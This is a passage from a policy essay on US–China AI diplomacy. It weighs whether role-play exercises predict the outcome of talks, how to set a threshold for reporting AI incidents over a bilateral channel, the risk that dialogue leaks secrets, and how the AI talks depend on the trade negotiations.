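An exercise can look predictive if the matches are chosen afterwards. Suppose a report on an exercise lists 20 obstacles, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of turning up in talks between Washington and Beijing. Even if the exercise had no predictive value, at least four would turn up about 89 per cent of the time. A reader who saw only those four would overrate the exercise. A fair comparison must also count the listed obstacles that never came up in the talks and the events that nobody listed.

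There are also too few talks to test a method. Under Biden there were one formal meeting and one leaders' statement, followed by three summits in about six months, all between the same two presidents. The Beijing summit shaped the Washington summit, so they are not independent tests. Even if every exercise had predicted the incident channel, that would count as only one correctly predicted outcome.

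The Miami summit offers a cleaner, though still small, test. Several groups could role-play it beforehand from the same role instructions, and the organisers could publish the results before the presidents meet. The organisers could ask, for example, whether the two governments will name the officials responsible for the incident channel, and whether China will confirm the military pledge in its own words. Unaided forecasters should answer the same questions, as they did in Green's studies, because if they also forecast correctly, the role-players' success would be little evidence that role-play helps.

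### A standing dialogue and joint exercises

The two governments now nominally have a continuing dialogue, so the debate is now about what it should do. In May, Xiao Qian, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on testing, shared terminology, a way to communicate about incidents, and joint or parallel scenario exercises. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the nuclear agreement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed red lines, since he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

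The incident channel is the obvious subject for a joint exercise. Public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, a modest risk threshold that may be the first they negotiate.

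The threshold for reporting incidents is hard to set. Suppose one country's developers record 1,000 incidents a year, of which five could harm the other country. If officials report four of those five but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the other government receives about 54 alerts, and only about one in 13 concerns an incident that could harm it. Its duty officers may soon stop reading them carefully. If the officials report less, they may leave out the one that looks like an attack. Xiao Qian is particularly worried that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A few hours of role-play with a mixture of real and harmless alerts would help both sides choose a workable rule, even if the players did not make the decisions their presidents would.

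Former US officials have made a more self-interested case for talking, which is that dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read this argument too, and it gives them a reason to send people who know very little. Singer has the same concern about American experts. He would not let them explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He wants the government to consult AI companies before each exchange so that nobody gives away secrets by accident.

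An exercise could reveal even more than a meeting. A rival watching American officials respond to a simulated incident would learn which agency takes charge, how long it takes to act, and what it fears most. The officials would know they were being watched and might feign calm or toughness. Schelling valued the freedom to try out ideas in games, and the officials would lose much of that freedom.

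Parallel exercises avoid some of this. Each government would run the same scenario at home, then share only the lessons it chose, such as a missing phone number or a disputed definition. But neither would see how the other reacts to its messages. The governments could start with parallel sessions and later run a short joint drill that tests only the channel, using an invented incident and no real systems.

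Chinese scholars also have objections. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI and scientific exchange, and wants developing countries to take part. Her first objection would apply directly to an exercise in which American organisers wrote the scenario and scored the results. The two sides could take turns writing scenarios, as the Brookings–Tsinghua participants did.

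American scepticism has more to do with results. The Geneva talks gave China a chance to press for chips, and critics fear that a standing dialogue would do the same while looking like progress. Trump may also want little from such a dialogue. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That objection applies more to a treaty than to an incident channel, which wouldn't limit anyone's models and could be useful in a crisis.

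The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, which creates a further risk. The current trade arrangement runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026). If a dispute over tariffs or rare earths ended the negotiations, the AI dialogue could stop too, when relations were at their worst and the governments were most likely to misread an incident. They would do better to give the incident channel its own staff and test it regularly, whatever happens to the trade talks.
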